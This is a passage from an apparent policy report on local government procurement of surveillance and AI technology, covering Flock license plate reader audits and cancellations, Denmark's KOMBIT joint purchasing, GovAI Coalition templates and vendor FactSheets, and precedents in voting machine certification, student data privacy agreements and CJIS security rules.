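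Flock's cameras photograph passing cars, and its software identifies each car's license plate, make, model and other details. Police use the system to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Customers can also search one another's cameras. An agency can join the national search tool only if it shares its own data, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*.

This arrangement gives police chiefs a reason to follow their neighbors that the smoking laws did not. Every agency that joins makes the network more useful to the others, so a chief may sign up for access to a neighboring town's cameras even if he does not see that town as a model. Joining takes little equipment. In June 2026, Imperial Beach, California, authorized the county sheriff to install four cameras, joining a growing number of jurisdictions in San Diego County that use the technology, according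 to GovTech's *Imperial Beach, Calif., Approves License Plate Readers* (2026).

The same design limits what one town's rules can do. A town can forbid its own officers to search for someone's immigration status, but officers elsewhere may also be searching its cameras. Cave Creek, a small Arizona town, canceled Flock in August 2026 partly because its officials concluded that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once the data had left the town's jurisdiction.

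### What the audits found

Illinois restricts sharing license plate data outside the state. In June 2025, after reports that Texas police had used Illinois cameras to look for a woman who had had an abortion, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced an audit of data sharing by 12 local agencies. In August, he reported that Flock had given U.S. Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data, and he ordered the company to stop. Capitol News Illinois reported that hundreds of out-of-state police agencies also had access.

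Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged limited pilot programs with the border agency and with Homeland Security Investigations. Langley (2025) wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that some of the company's public statements had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information." Giannoulias said that Flock's leaders had not known about the border pilot, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. If so, a police department that relied on the company's assurances had little chance of learning about the pilot, and it took an office with statewide authority to find it.

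Two California cities found problems in their own records. In July 2025, Berkeley's police discovered that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP," the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. In Mountain View, a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of 30 cameras without the city's knowledge. A review by the City of Berkeley (2026) found that more than 250 California agencies made about 600,000 unauthorized searches over more than a year. *Procurement Power*, an article on the 2025 cancellations, warns that cities come to depend on vendors for critical decisions about data, and Mountain View's default setting was such a decision. Mountain View's police chief shut the cameras off on February 2, 2026, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later.

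Cities did not always drop Flock after an audit, and some dropped it without finding misuse. Springfield, Illinois, kept Flock after the state audit, according to Illinois Times. San José, which founded the GovAI Coalition, kept its cameras in March 2026 but scaled back parts of the program. Tempe, Arizona, audited its system every month and found no misuse, but shut it off in August because its mayor considered the risk of misuse too great.

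In November 2025, San Diego's privacy board reported that Flock and the police were not complying with the city's surveillance ordinance. It urged the council to suspend use of Flock's license plate readers until the police revised their annual report on them. The council voted the next month to let police keep Flock and 53 other technologies, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Eleven months later it voted unanimously to shut the cameras off, the campaign site DeFlock The USA reports. The board had the expertise to review the technology but, like some reviewers in other cities, could only advise.

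### Leaving Flock

Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. That is about 4 percent of the more than 5,000 communities that use Flock's products. The company told TechSpot that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. If that ratio covered all 165 departures that Secure Justice counted this year, Flock would have gained about 1,650 cities in eight months. That is hard to reconcile with the company's customer total, which it already put at more than 5,000 soon after the Illinois audit. Flock may be counting only contracts that expired, and it has not disclosed how many new customers it has.

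States probably sped up some of the cancellations. On August 28, Governor Greg Abbott barred Texas agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, and El Paso and several smaller cities and counties then ended their contracts. Several Florida sheriffs did the same after Governor Ron DeSantis criticized plate readers, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). Neither governor had ordered local governments to cancel. Residents in both states were also protesting, so it is unclear how much the governors contributed.

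Leaving cost Tempe fairly little compared with the county in the example. Its contract was worth $80,000, it decided not to buy a replacement, and it had no long archive to convert because the system automatically deletes plate data unless police tie it to a case. The hardware was still a nuisance. *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026) reports that a month after Plymouth canceled, Flock had not said when it would remove its cameras, and that the police chief unplugged them himself. In Hood County, Texas, whose board had earlier imposed new software on its justices of the peace, a constable unplugged and covered three plate readers, according to the blog Breached.Company (2026).

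The same blog reports that Denver replaced Flock with plate readers from Axon, the body camera company. The switch solved the city's problem with Flock but may have made it more dependent on Axon.

These cancellations show that local governments can drop a product that police can work without. They are weak evidence about payroll or court records systems, which have to keep running.

Demanding better terms proved harder than leaving, even for a very large buyer. In July 2026, the Los Angeles Police Department said it would not renew its contract with Flock because the terms gave the company ownership of the data. This seems to conflict with Flock's statement that customers own what the cameras record. The city's inspector general had also alleged that in two months the department investigated 161 car owners because the system wrongly listed their cars as stolen. By early September, the department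 and Flock were still negotiating.

### Did one state's rules reach everyone?

One government's strict requirements can help others if the vendor finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to maintain two versions. If Illinois requires a safeguard, for example, a town in Kansas would then get it for free. This incentive is weaker for software than for cars. A carmaker would need a second production line to offer a second engine, but a software company can turn a feature on for one account and off for another at almost no expense.

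Flock's record since 2025 tests the argument.

| Change | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Out-of-state agencies lose access through the national search tool (June 2025) | Illinois, California and Virginia |
| Filter blocks searches made for immigration enforcement or reproductive care (from June 2025) | Automatic in eight states; for reproductive care only, in eight more and Washington, D.C.; optional elsewhere |
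| Federal agencies lose access to statewide and national searches (by February 2026) | Everywhere |
| Standard retention falls from 30 days to seven; each search needs a case code; an audit tool becomes mandatory (announced August 2026) | All law enforcement customers |

Flock Safety launched the filter on June 12, 2025, in response to Illinois, to keep impermissible searches away from that state's data. By November, the company was offering it to every agency, but according to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), it was automatic only in states whose laws clearly prohibited such searches. Elsewhere, an administrator had to turn it on. Flock Safety's *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks* (2026) rejects a "one-size-fits-all approach."

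Strict states therefore gave departments elsewhere an optional setting, but each department has to find it and turn it on. A department with a privacy officer may do so, while a department with six officers may not know the setting exists. Small departments also have less detailed body camera policies, which suggests that many would leave it off.

The filter is also weaker than described because it relies on the reason an officer gives for the search. An officer who gives a vague or false reason could probably get past it. Flock says the platform does not log blocked searches, so auditors can't count them.

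Some later changes did apply to every customer. A case code for each search was optional before it became mandatory. Langley told the Associated Press that many of the August 2026 changes turned optional guardrails into requirements, which customers must adopt by January 1. The cost of maintaining two versions can't explain this, since Flock could have kept the old retention period for customers who wanted it. Flock made the changes amid cancellations, bills in Congress and a *Washington Post* investigation of officers who had used the cameras to follow former partners. No single buyer's contract clause produced them, and the effects of the other pressures can't be separated.

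The general changes also fell short of what the strictest critics wanted. The American Civil Liberties Union called the shorter retention period a possible step in the right direction and the other changes "retreads." Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, objected that police officers would still decide whom to search for, without a judge. TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026) reports that in November, Flock's policy director supported state-by-state laws but not a warrant requirement. State-by-state rules suit Flock because it can already adjust its settings by state, while a warrant requirement would change how officers use the product wherever it applied.

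This evidence comes from one company that was under unusually intense criticism. A rule about the underlying AI model might reach more of a vendor's other customers than a rule about settings, because training and maintaining a second model costs much more than adding a setting. But developers can also change a model's behavior for each customer with filters and instructions, so a buyer who wants a safeguard to reach other customers should ask whether the vendor can turn it off for them.

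### Buying as one customer in Denmark

Buyers that are too weak to win their demands alone can act as one customer. Denmark's municipalities set out to do this in the 2010s, when they depended heavily on the vendor KMD. Many faced substantial price increases when they renegotiated for the 17 systems that only KMD supplied, according to DKNyt's *KOMBIT skal kortlægge KMD priser*, a Danish news report. This fits the example above, since a vendor can raise its price up to what it would cost the buyer to leave.

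KMD also worked to keep competitors out. Documents from an unannounced inspection showed that it had urged municipalities to sign contracts and not to hold tenders, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The IT-company KMD's strategy to urge municipalities to sign it-contracts with KMD* (2012). Two years earlier, the authority had examined 34 municipalities' purchases of one KMD product, including whether they could still end the contracts.

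The municipalities' answer was KOMBIT, a company wholly owned by their national association. It pools their buying power, negotiates on their behalf and leads the development of shared systems. One early task was to find out what they were paying. With their authorization, KOMBIT asked KMD for price data for 2009 to 2012, but the first batch mostly contained expected use instead of the amounts KMD had billed. Even a buyer representing much of the country depended on the vendor for the facts it needed to bargain.

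KOMBIT then ran tenders to replace KMD's products in three core areas: cash benefits, sickness benefits and the overview of each resident's cases. Albertslund Kommune's *KOMBIT Monopolbrudsprojekter*, a page for the municipality's staff, describes how KOMBIT also bought shared infrastructure to support the municipalities' IT systems. New suppliers could connect to these common systems instead of negotiating with KMD for each link, which addressed the parts of lock-in that were hardest to remove. KOMBIT's *Generelle vilkår*, which sets out the terms for joining, includes a section on how to end existing KMD contracts, so a small municipality could get both a replacement and instructions for leaving KMD from KOMBIT.

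In KOMBIT's early years, its management admitted that it had underestimated the amount and nature of the work, and that municipalities used to KMD had doubted whether a new body could take its place.

KOMBIT brought competition to systems that had had one supplier, but it is harder to establish how much the municipalities saved. Better figures exist for SKI, a separate joint purchaser owned by the Danish state and the municipalities' association. SKI reports that about 1,000 public bodies bought 14.3 billion kroner of goods and services through its agreements in 2023, around two-thirds of it IT. It estimates that they saved about 2 billion kroner, including the cost of some 2,000 tenders they did not have to run.

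American purchasing cooperatives also pool demand, but they typically approve many suppliers and leave each government to choose and negotiate. KOMBIT instead writes the requirements for a shared need and chooses a system to meet them. A safety requirement in such a tender would apply to every municipality that joined, including those without staff who can interpret a test report. KOMBIT's best-known tenders focused on price and competition, though, so they illustrate the bargaining method but provide little evidence about AI safety terms.

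Copying the method in the United States would be difficult. Denmark has only 98 municipalities, averaging about 60,000 residents each, with a single association and national laws that require them all to administer the same benefits. A single American state can have more than 2,000 municipalities, and its counties may run different programs under different officers. A state association of counties could still try the method for one system that all its members need, such as property tax records. The counties would share the system's price, but an error in how it screened claims or valued homes would affect all of them at once, and no neighboring county would have a different product whose results might reveal it.

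## Do shared policy templates and vendor disclosures change what is bought?

Hundreds of American local governments have agreed on common questions and contract clauses for AI, which each government uses in its own purchases. American local governments seldom buy AI jointly, the way Denmark's municipalities bought their benefits software. The shared templates have spread quickly, but vendors often leave the most important questions unanswered, and there is very little public evidence that a template or a local AI policy has changed what a government bought.

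### How the GovAI Coalition began and grew

The GovAI Coalition grew out of the kind of refusal that the seven cities' employees described. In 2023, San José's AI and privacy staff asked vendors how their products handled privacy and data, and the vendors were hesitant to answer. According to *Government AI Coalition*, the coalition's page on its history, officials elsewhere had the same complaint, and San José proposed that they join forces. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting that November, and the coalition published its first templates on March 13, 2024.

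At that point the GovAI Coalition had more than 150 member agencies. By April 2026 it had more than 900, with over 3,000 individual members, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. Even if every member agency were an American local government, the coalition would include only about 1 percent of the country's 91,438 local governments, and some members are state, federal or foreign agencies.

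Members also tend to be large. The first 150 or so agencies represented 100 million Americans, an average of more than 600,000 per agency, according to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024). State agencies raise that average, and a few small rural towns joined. But the coalition lists six cities on its board, including San Diego and San Antonio, along with Colorado's revenue department and a transit district in Oregon.

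On April 7, 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer and the coalition's chair, told the council that being a city initiative limited the coalition's ability to grow and raise money. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation pays for the transition, which the city expected to take about nine months. No city will have a reserved seat on the board, whose members will serve as individuals.

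The coalition also plans to earn money from events, training and private-sector sponsorship. Sponsors could include AI vendors, so a group that formed because vendors withheld information may come to depend on income from some of them. The coalition plans to keep government officials in control of its board, which reduces that risk.

### What the templates commit people to

The GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* is a template that staff fill in with their agency's name and officers and take to their council or county board for approval. A government that adopts it unchanged commits to reviewing AI systems for risk, obtaining a FactSheet from each vendor, binding contractors to a standard addendum and following an incident plan. The policy lets the executive office order a department to stop using a system. It also requires departments to retire any system that no longer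 benefits residents, unless the city manager or council grants an exception. Employees who break the policy risk discipline, up to dismissal.

The incident plan describes what to do when something goes wrong, such as an AI system leaking confidential information or routinely producing inaccurate results. It adapts federal guidance on computer security incidents.

The addendum, called the vendor agreement, binds the supplier. A purchasing officer attaches it to a request for proposals and then to the contract. Its ten provisions include requirements on performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The vendor must also submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. That duty could help when AI features are added mid-contract, because a vendor that changed its system without updating the FactSheet would be in breach. Vendors that list a product in the GovAI Coalition's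 online registry make a similar pledge, but a buyer can't easily enforce it if it isn't in the contract.

The agreement has two practical limits. Each government's legal, purchasing and IT staff have to adapt it, and the vendor has to sign it.

Some agencies write their own terms. The *Artificial Intelligence Terms Annex* from WMATA, the Washington area's transit authority, has suppliers promise that they run an AI program and follow "good industry practice" on matters such as bias, safety and transparency. The promise binds suppliers, but a court would have trouble deciding what counts as good industry practice because the field has few settled practices.

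Shared contracts could bring the coalition's terms to governments that have no lawyers. Slides by the GovAI Coalition (2025) describe an online hub with more than 50 AI contracts that members can share. If one of those contracts already included the vendor agreement, a town that piggybacked on it would get the ten provisions without negotiating. The slides don't give the number of contracts that include the agreement.

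### What vendors wrote on the form

When the templates came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published an article, co-written by a San José city employee, that called the FactSheet and the contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI. The coalition hoped to have 200 FactSheets in its registry by March 2025, but that August it counted just over 50.

*Disclosure or Marketing?*, published in April 2026, examines what vendors put on the form. Its authors include Nari Johnson, who led the study of seven cities. Two of the researchers read 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, scored the answers separately, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. They used a three-point scale that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had designed for judging transparency in public-sector AI. One point meant little or no relevant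 information, two meant partial disclosure, and three meant substantive disclosure. They looked for each kind of information only under the questions that called for it, so a vendor did not lose points for leaving test results out of an answer about something else.

Vendors did best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got the middle one and seven got the top one. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods." In a typical middle-scoring answer, the maker of a permit-review tool said it had used past project files from municipal permit offices but did not say which municipalities, which would matter to a town with unusual building rules.

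Twenty-one of the 39 reported no performance results, though the form has a question about them. Eighteen of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Others answered with business results. One vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

Vendors that did report accuracy rarely described the test. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing," but a score like that depends on the mix of questions tested. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 98 percent of questions about trash collection and 78 percent of questions about permits. If 60 percent of the test questions are about trash and the rest are about permits, it scores 90 percent. In a town where 70 percent of residents' questions are about permits and the rest are about trash, it is right only 84 percent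 of the time. The town can't tell from the 90 percent score that more than one in five permit answers will be wrong. None of the 39 vendors reported results on a public dataset, which would have let others repeat the test.

### Why vendors disclose so little

The researchers also interviewed 19 people about the form, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Many of the vendors treated it as advertising. The coalition publishes many completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so the form may be a customer's first sight of a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors usually have to complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, but the coalition mostly checks that the answers are complete, without judging their accuracy or technical quality, so vague answers can pass.

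Detailed disclosures can hurt vendors, who told researchers that anything they write to a government may reach a competitor through a public records request. They were especially protective of how they instruct and adjust their models, because this often distinguishes one small company's product from another's. Small firms without lawyers found the legal risk hardest to judge.

Some vendors don't have the information. Many build their products on a language model from another company, such as OpenAI, and can't find out what data it was trained on. Several participants suggested adding a standard list of common models for vendors to choose from. This would be easy to do and would help a township that wanted to buy only products built on models that someone else had tested.

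Buyers often can't use the technical detail they receive, and both vendors and officials said that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret it. A finance specialist from the smallest place in the study, a city of a little over 20,000 people, did not want to know how the AI worked and asked instead, "how does it solve the problem?" Agencies often rely on certificates of a company's security and management practices, but nothing comparable exists for how a model behaves or whether it is biased.

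Together, these reasons give vendors little incentive to be candid. A vendor that publishes its error rates takes a risk, and its customers may not be able to tell its answers from a rival's marketing.

### Is the form still useful?

The researchers think the FactSheet is mainly useful for starting a conversation. They don't consider it a failure, because in their view people expect too much of it when they treat it as an evaluation. For example, one vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through mandatory human review. A buyer learns little from this alone, but could then ask who does the reviewing and what they check. A privacy specialist in a city of more than 750,000 described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to try to catch it out.

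This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes from what participants told the researchers, who did not collect vendors' follow-up answers and compare them with the written ones. The participants had also chosen to work with the coalition, so they were probably more committed to openness than most vendors and buyers, and other vendors may well disclose even less. Follow-up conversations also require someone in the government with the time and knowledge to hold them, and a small town may have nobody who can tell that the first answer was incomplete.

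The researchers advise local governments not to use the form for rigorous technical evaluation and urge the coalition not to base a quality certificate on it alone. They recommend adding independent audits and trial runs, and helping governments share how past purchases turned out. Sharing experience would suit small governments best, because a clerk can phone another clerk without technical training.

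Kim and Kesari, in their memo for the Federation of American Scientists, want states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. Vendors that left answers blank could then lose business. But they would still worry about competitors unless their answers were kept confidential, and they would still know little about models they did not build. The researchers leave open whether mandatory disclosure works better than voluntary disclosure. They suggest studying New York City's law on AI in hiring, which makes vague answers harder to give by specifying the calculation that a bias audit must report.

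### What local policies prohibit

A vendor's answers matter most when a local rule attaches a consequence to them. Such rules are now fairly common among larger governments. The Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed those of 21 cities and counties and found that many resemble one another.

Los Angeles County's policy, which its board approved on November 17, 2026, fits that pattern. According to MyNewsLA's *LA County Supervisors Approve AI Policy* (2026), county departments must follow eight principles, beginning with human-centered design and ending with workforce empowerment. The GovAI Coalition's template lists the same eight in the same order, so the county probably borrowed them or both drew on a common source. The prohibitions in the policy and the template also overlap.

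| Use of AI | GovAI Coalition's sample list | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with large effects on people and no meaningful human review | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Social scoring, or rating people by their behavior or personal traits | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Manipulating people's thinking or behavior | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Covert surveillance | Prohibits real-time, covert biometric identification | Prohibits covert tracking |
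| Reading emotions from faces or movements | Prohibited | Not on MyNewsLA's list |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Not on MyNewsLA's list |
| Putting nonpublic information into unapproved AI platforms | Not on the list | Prohibited |
| Using unapproved AI platforms for official decisions | Not on the list | Prohibited |

Some of these prohibitions will change very little, because few counties planned to score their residents. The rules on unapproved platforms are more likely to matter, because they cover free accounts, which never go through a purchasing office, and don't need a vendor's agreement. The county also bars employees from treating AI-generated work as authoritative until a person has checked it.

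The policy allows no exceptions, but it could be weaker in practice. The board letter projected no fiscal impact, so oversight will fall to existing staff, shared among the chief information officer, the chief information security officer, the chief privacy officer and IT managers in each department. The county board's control over the sheriff, the district attorney and the assessor also has limits, because Los Angeles County voters elect them.

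Los Angeles County's board also took two and a half years to approve a policy after asking for a proposal. Davenport (2024), in *Development of Los Angeles County’s Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework*, notes that the board made the request in May 2024 and gave staff 90 days. The coalition had published its template two months before the request, so the wait suggests that finding the words was not the main difficulty.

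Small governments without an AI policy already have texts to copy, and more guidance keeps appearing. The National League of Cities' *Creating AI Policy or Guidelines in Your City* (2026) came out in October. In November, Georgia's technology agency released a playbook intended especially for cities and counties without AI teams (Quinlan, 2026, *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*).

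### Has a policy changed a purchase?

The clearest case is still a single purchasing decision described in Johnson and colleagues' interviews. An unnamed city's mandatory AI review let a reviewer turn down a vendor that called its performance data proprietary.

Sonoma County, California, comes closest to publishing a record of enforcement. Its IT department and lawyers review AI tools under the county's written policy, and Sonoma County's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations & Restrictions* lists the outcomes and conditions for use, so employees can look up whether a tool is allowed. San Diego County's *Artificial intelligence* page lists the systems the county uses alongside its commitments to review risks and have people check outputs, so a reporter or resident can compare those systems with the policy. Neither page shows that the policy changed what the county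 bought.

The coalition measures uptake. It set a goal of 100 agencies with policies or practices based on its templates by March 2025, and it says members have since written such policies. More than 300 public bodies have used the FactSheet. No one seems to have counted the purchases that a FactSheet stopped or the contracts that a vendor agreement improved. Without such counts, it is hard to know how much the reviews in San José and Colorado change what is bought, though the Federation of American Scientists memo calls them "proven."

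Some effects would be hard to see even if they were common. A purchase that a reviewer stops leaves no contract, and a vendor may quietly improve its product after a difficult meeting. Many of the policies are also very new. But the evidence on how AI enters local government suggests a small effect on purchases, since the reviews mostly begin with a procurement request and much AI arrives without one. San Diego's council kept its plate readers for most of another year even after the city's privacy board found the police out of compliance. Researchers could test the effect directly by comparing contracts for the same product with and without the vendor agreement.

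### San José's review, and a borough with no reviewer

San José's privacy office reviews technology purchases that involve AI, according to the city's description in the GovAI Coalition's manual. The city also updated its policy framework the same week its leaders voted to make the coalition an independent nonprofit, StateScoop reports (*San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent*). The coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) gives a procedure for this kind of review that other governments can copy.

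A department first describes what it wants to buy and why. The officer in charge of AI then rates the risk based on whether people can opt out and how severe the harm could be. Severity depends on what the system produces, how closely people oversee it, which part of someone's life it affects, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Predictive policing, facial recognition and license plate readers always get a review, but a tool that recommends videos on the city's website may not need one. According to the handbook, many cases are unclear, such as a chatbot that tells residents how to apply for benefits.

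For riskier systems, the department fills in an impact assessment and the vendor fills in a FactSheet. Staff may ask for public comments, especially from people the system would affect. The AI and cybersecurity offices then approve the purchase, reject it or recommend changes. After approval, the government adds the system to a public inventory, trains the people who will use it and publishes yearly figures on its performance.

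The handbook also covers two situations that an ordinary purchasing review tends to miss. A vendor's product update can start a new review, and staff should find out whether consultants the government hires are using AI to analyze data or write reports.

Suppose a company supplies software for handling building complaints to both a large city and a borough of 2,000 people, and adds an AI feature that ranks complaints by urgency. Residents can't opt out, and a bad ranking could leave a dangerous staircase uninspected for months. In the city, the update could lead to a review, and the AI officer might insist that an inspector read every complaint whatever its rank. In the borough, the secretary may not notice the feature. If she does, she has to describe the purchase, rate its risk, read the FactSheet and approve the result herself, without a second opinion.

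The GovAI Coalition's slides advise small governments that one employee can fill several roles, and that the "AI Expert" can start as a volunteer and learn through the coalition. This is good advice for a town with 60 employees but much less useful to a borough with four, because the coalition's starter guide divides the templates among leaders, AI experts, purchasing and legal staff, and cybersecurity staff. If the borough adopted the template policy without editing it, the secretary would break it the first time she skipped a review, and under its terms she could lose her job. In practice, the borough would probably ignore the policy.

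A borough could do more with a page of prohibitions and a short list of approved tools. It could copy the list from a county like Sonoma, whose IT staff and lawyers have already reviewed the tools. This takes far less capacity than copying the county's review procedure. But the borough would have to buy the same version on similar terms, because a county's approval of a paid chatbot with data protections doesn't cover the free version.

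## How did earlier standards reach thousands of local governments?

National technical standards for voting machines and police data have reached even small governments without technical staff, largely because someone else tests the machines and because a police department that ignores the data rules risks losing databases it needs every day. Standards that leave the work to each government have spread more slowly, even when the law requires them or the service is free.

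### Voting machines

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that writes guidelines for voting systems and certifies the systems that meet them. Federal law does not require states or counties to use the guidelines, so any obligation comes from state law. Nearly 93 percent of states, territories and the District of Columbia require testing and certification, and about 46 percent of states use the federal guidelines, according to the commission's *The EAC Announces First Certified Voting System to Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* (2025). Others require testing to federal standards or by a federally accredited laboratory. In most of the country, therefore, county clerks can choose only machines that have already been tested.

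To have a voting system certified, the manufacturer applies to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, agrees on a test plan with an accredited private laboratory, and fixes any problems the laboratory finds. A system may face about 1,200 requirements and 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests, for which the manufacturer typically pays about $1 million, according to the commission's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026). The commission reviews the results and keeps a verified copy of the software, called a trusted build, with a digital fingerprint that can confirm a machine is running the certified version. Many states then run their own review. Texas sends each system to an independent panel of examiners, while Maryland selects one system for the whole state.

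Testing costs little compared with the machines. The commission estimates that replacing all the voting equipment in the country's roughly 6,460 election jurisdictions would cost $2.71 billion, or about $420,000 each on average. Ten full tests would add a total of $10 million, less than half a percent.

The slow part is getting certified machines after a new standard is adopted. The commission adopted version 2.0 of its guidelines in February 2021, and the first certified product came almost four and a half years later.

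| Step for version 2.0 | Date | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the guidelines | February 2021 | – |
| First laboratory accredited to test to them | December 2022 | 1 year 10 months |
| First manufacturer applies | February 2023 | 2 years |
| First system certified (Hart InterCivic) | July 2025 | 4 years 5 months |
| Second system certified (Smartmatic) | November 2025 | 4 years 9 months |
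| VotingWorks announces its certification | September 2026 | 5 years 7 months |

Version 1.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines came out in 2005, and the first system was certified under it just over three years later. No manufacturer ever submitted a system under version 1.1, from 2015. By October 2026, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* listed four systems under version 2.0, including an update to Hart's. Another manufacturer, ES&S, had submitted two systems but neither had been certified, according to its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and its customers were voting on version 1.0 machines.

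After voting machines are certified, states have to approve them and counties have to buy them before they reach polling places. Hart InterCivic counted Texas as the sixth state to approve its system. Counties have historically kept their equipment for 9.7 years on average, and a simulation by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission predicts that they will replace about 54 percent of current equipment by 2032, though not always with version 2.0 machines. Counties may keep or buy machines certified to the older versions unless state law forbids it, according to the commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). Without a large commitment of federal money, it could take decades for the new standard to become the norm, according to Michigan Public's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars* (2026).

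The method has had longer to work for Version 1.0, which most voting equipment now in use meets. The number of registered voters in a jurisdiction is a poor predictor of its equipment's age, so small counties and towns do not, on average, vote on older machines than large ones, even though larger governments tend to adopt new rules first. Federal money helped. Congress gave election officials $3.65 billion in the years after the 2002 act, and they spent much of it on new machines.

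Small jurisdictions still have problems that certification can't solve. In 2018, only 11 states told federal auditors that they covered the full cost of new equipment. Small offices also lack staff time for training. One state official said a manufacturer seemed interested only in the state's largest county.

Strict rules can also keep old machines in use. Some state laws name an outdated version of the guidelines, and where its requirements conflict with version 2.0, the law may in effect ban the newest machines. In Louisiana, the governor voided a 2018 contract for new machines because of mistakes in the bidding. A 2021 law then delayed the purchase further by requiring the state to assess systems against certification standards before bidding could start. Louisiana's equipment now averages about 14 years old, among the oldest in the country.

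### Student data

School districts use many apps that hold children's names, grades and test results, and few districts have a lawyer to negotiate privacy terms with each vendor. To solve this problem, the Student Data Privacy Consortium, part of the Access 4 Learning Community, offers a standard contract called the National Data Privacy Agreement. Its most useful part is a two-page attachment called the General Offer of Terms.

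One district first signs the student data privacy agreement with a vendor. If the vendor also signs the attachment, it offers the same privacy terms to any other district that signs. The offer covers only privacy, so Access 4 Learning Community's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement Version 2.0* leaves price and contract length to each district and the vendor. In May 2026, for example, Wilson Language (2026), which sells reading programs, signed an agreement with Delta County School District 50J in Colorado. To get the same protection, another district signs its own service agreement with the company, fills in its name and contact details on the form, and notifies the company that it accepts.

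Wallis (2026) told Vermont legislators that districts and vendors have signed more than 275,000 standard agreements since 2016. That averages about 22 for each of the country's roughly 12,500 independent school districts, but the distribution is probably uneven, and a few thousand active districts could account for most of the total. Nobody seems to have published the share of districts that use the agreements. Wallis presented the total as evidence that the approach is effective. It is good evidence that districts and vendors find the form convenient, but it does not show whether vendors kept their promises.

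The agreement spread without a national deadline or a federal mandate. Signing saves a vendor from negotiating privacy terms with every district. A small district gains even more, because its superintendent only has to sign a form to get terms that a district with more bargaining power may have negotiated. Piggybacking on another government's contract also transfers terms, but the buyer must accept that contract's price and product. The school agreement separates privacy from price, so it could in principle cover a free app too.

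The consortium's approach is weak on enforcement. Its registry stores signed agreements, so a district can see which vendors have made promises, but a signature doesn't show how a vendor handles data. A small district can also do little about a vendor that declines to make the offer.

One version of the Student Data Privacy Consortium's form also lets the vendor withdraw the offer three years after signing, or sooner if privacy laws or the product change materially. A vendor that added a major AI feature could then stop offering the old terms to new districts when they had more reason to want them. Districts that had already accepted would seem to keep their terms, because the clause applies to the offer.

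### Police databases

The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Division gives police access to national records such as fingerprints and criminal histories. Agencies that use the data have to follow the CJIS Security Policy. The policy's requirements include access control, staff training, incident response and physical security, according to *CJIS Security Policy* (Campbell, 2024), a presentation by the division's deputy information security officer.

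The best-known recent change is that, since October 1, 2024, any system that creates or stores this information has had to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device, in addition to a password. *CJIS Security Policy Updates* (Navarro, 2024), a notice to agencies in Washington State, gives the example of an employee who locks a computer to go to the restroom and has to use both proofs again to get back in. An employee who stays logged in for 12 hours also has to authenticate again.

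Agencies audit themselves every year and undergo a formal audit every three years, according to Fusz, writing for the law firm Wilson Elser. An agency that falls short may have to follow a corrective action plan. In the worst case, it loses access to the databases, so an officer at a traffic stop can't see whether the driver has an outstanding warrant. An agency out of compliance also can't apply for federal criminal justice grants, according to Texas Town & City, the magazine of the Texas Municipal League.

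There appears to be no public figure for the share of agencies that comply, but full compliance is probably far from universal, since even a statewide force has had trouble. Specops' *CJIS v6.1 Compliance Risks* describes a June 2025 audit in which the FBI found gaps in the Washington State Patrol's multi-factor authentication. Specops sells login security software and benefits when agencies worry about audits, but the finding is specific enough to be useful. Police Chief Magazine's *Meeting the CJIS Authentication Compliance Deadline* points out that small agencies have less money and expertise. NIST, the federal standards agency, published technical guidance because agencies can struggle to implement the login rule.

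The FBI also has good reasons not to use its strongest penalty, cutting off database access, very often. Cutting off a six-officer department would put its officers at risk and deprive neighboring departments of its cooperation. A corrective action plan lets the department keep its access while it comes into compliance. The threat still matters because a police chief can't work normally for even a day without the databases, whereas the chief can ignore a city's AI principles for years without consequence.

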